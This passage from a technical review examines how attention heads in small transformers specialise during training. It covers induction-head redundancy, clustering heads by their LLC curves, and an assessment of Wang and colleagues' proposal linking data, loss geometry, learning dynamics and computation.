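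The models also predict that heads with the same function may diverge once some of them become redundant. In Yüksel and colleagues' model, heads that become redundant go on to learn the second and third patterns. The turnover in larger models looks similar, but it could have other causes, and nobody has shown that a head lost its function because another head had made it redundant. To test this, researchers could restart training from a checkpoint with several induction heads, permanently disable all but one of them, and see whether the remaining head keeps its function more often than it does when the others are active.

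If the division of a shared job depends on the random start, the height of a head's curve should vary between runs more than its shape. Consistent with this, Wang and colleagues found that shape-based clustering carried over to new seeds better than their other methods. If heads diverge from a common course one by one, Euclidean k-means will tend to group those that diverge late with those that never do. Suppose a head's curve differs from the common course by 5 at every checkpoint after it diverges. Over ten checkpoints, a head that diverges after the second ends up 14.1 from the common course, but one that diverges after the eighth ends up only 7.1 away. The later head may not get its own group, even if its function is just as distinct.

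This fits only loosely with the idea that the multigram heads are the ones that stayed on the common trajectory, because the heads that stay on it in Yüksel and colleagues' model all do the same thing, while the multigram heads do different things.

### Four kinds of structure

Wang and colleagues place their own results within a broader proposal. They suggest that researchers can best understand a network's internal structure by relating four things:

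- the patterns in the data
- the geometry of the loss, such as the LLC
- the course of learning, including its stages
- the computation in the trained network, such as heads and circuits

They compare this to how mathematicians and physicists study an object through its correspondence with a different one, and say their work only begins to establish such a correspondence for two-layer attention-only transformers. Part of the idea comes from psychology. Timothy Rogers and James McClelland argued in 2004 that properties that vary together in the environment trigger "waves of differentiation" in a learning network, and Saxe and colleagues later gave this argument a mathematical basis.

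The four kinds of structure form six pairs, and the support for each is uneven:

| Link | Support from the mathematical models | Evidence from the two-layer language model |
|---|---|---|
| Data and learning | Strong: stronger patterns come first | Order of stages, with dependence between heads as another possible cause |
| Data and computation | Partial: the data supply the functions but don't fix how heads share them | One induction head suits code |
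| Data and geometry | Partial: the data set the curvature near the start | LLCs of induction heads are higher on code |
| Geometry and learning | Partial: curvature sets which way heads separate | LLC turning points mark stages |
| Learning and computation | Mixed: one path can lead to several functions | Curves match head types |
| Geometry and computation | None for the LLC | Curves match head types |

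These models describe geometry mostly through the curvature of the loss. In Sagitova and colleagues' model, for example, the loss curves downwards most steeply along the direction in which the signal varies most, so the heads separate along that direction first. The calculation connects data, geometry and learning, but it doesn't involve the LLC.

Curvature and the LLC can differ greatly in a deep linear network. Suppose the network learns one pattern of strength $s$ through a weight $w_1$ in the first layer and $w_2$ in the second, both equal to $\sqrt{a}$, with a loss of $\tfrac12(s-w_1w_2)^2$. With $w_2$ fixed, the curvature in $w_1$ is $w_2^2=a(t)$, so it follows the S-shaped learning curve exactly. The true weight-refined LLC of $w_1$ is 1/2 once the network has learned the pattern, whatever the pattern's strength. But Wang and colleagues' settings localise the estimate strongly, so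 they would give 0.19 for a strength of 4 and 0.12 for a strength of 2. Halfway through learning the stronger pattern, the checkpoint lies on a slope, and the estimate would be about −24. An estimated curve can therefore reflect a pattern's strength and timing without accurately measuring complexity.

The proposal looks wrong if it means that each kind of structure determines the others. In the regression model, heads can divide the work in many ways and still reach the same final loss on the same data. In the deep linear network, components can follow different trajectories even when the function's trajectory is the same. The weaker claim that the four kinds of structure constrain one another is plausible, but Wang and colleagues define "structure" so broadly that this claim would be hard to refute.

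Identifying heads by their curves depends most on the link between the LLC and what a head computes, which remains a conjecture supported mainly by one small architecture. The link would be easy to test in Yüksel and colleagues' three-head transformer, because the experimenter sets the strength of every pattern and can see which head learns it. If the heads' LLC curves separated when their attention did, and changing the pattern strengths shifted both separations by the same amount, the result would support the link in a case where each head's function is known.
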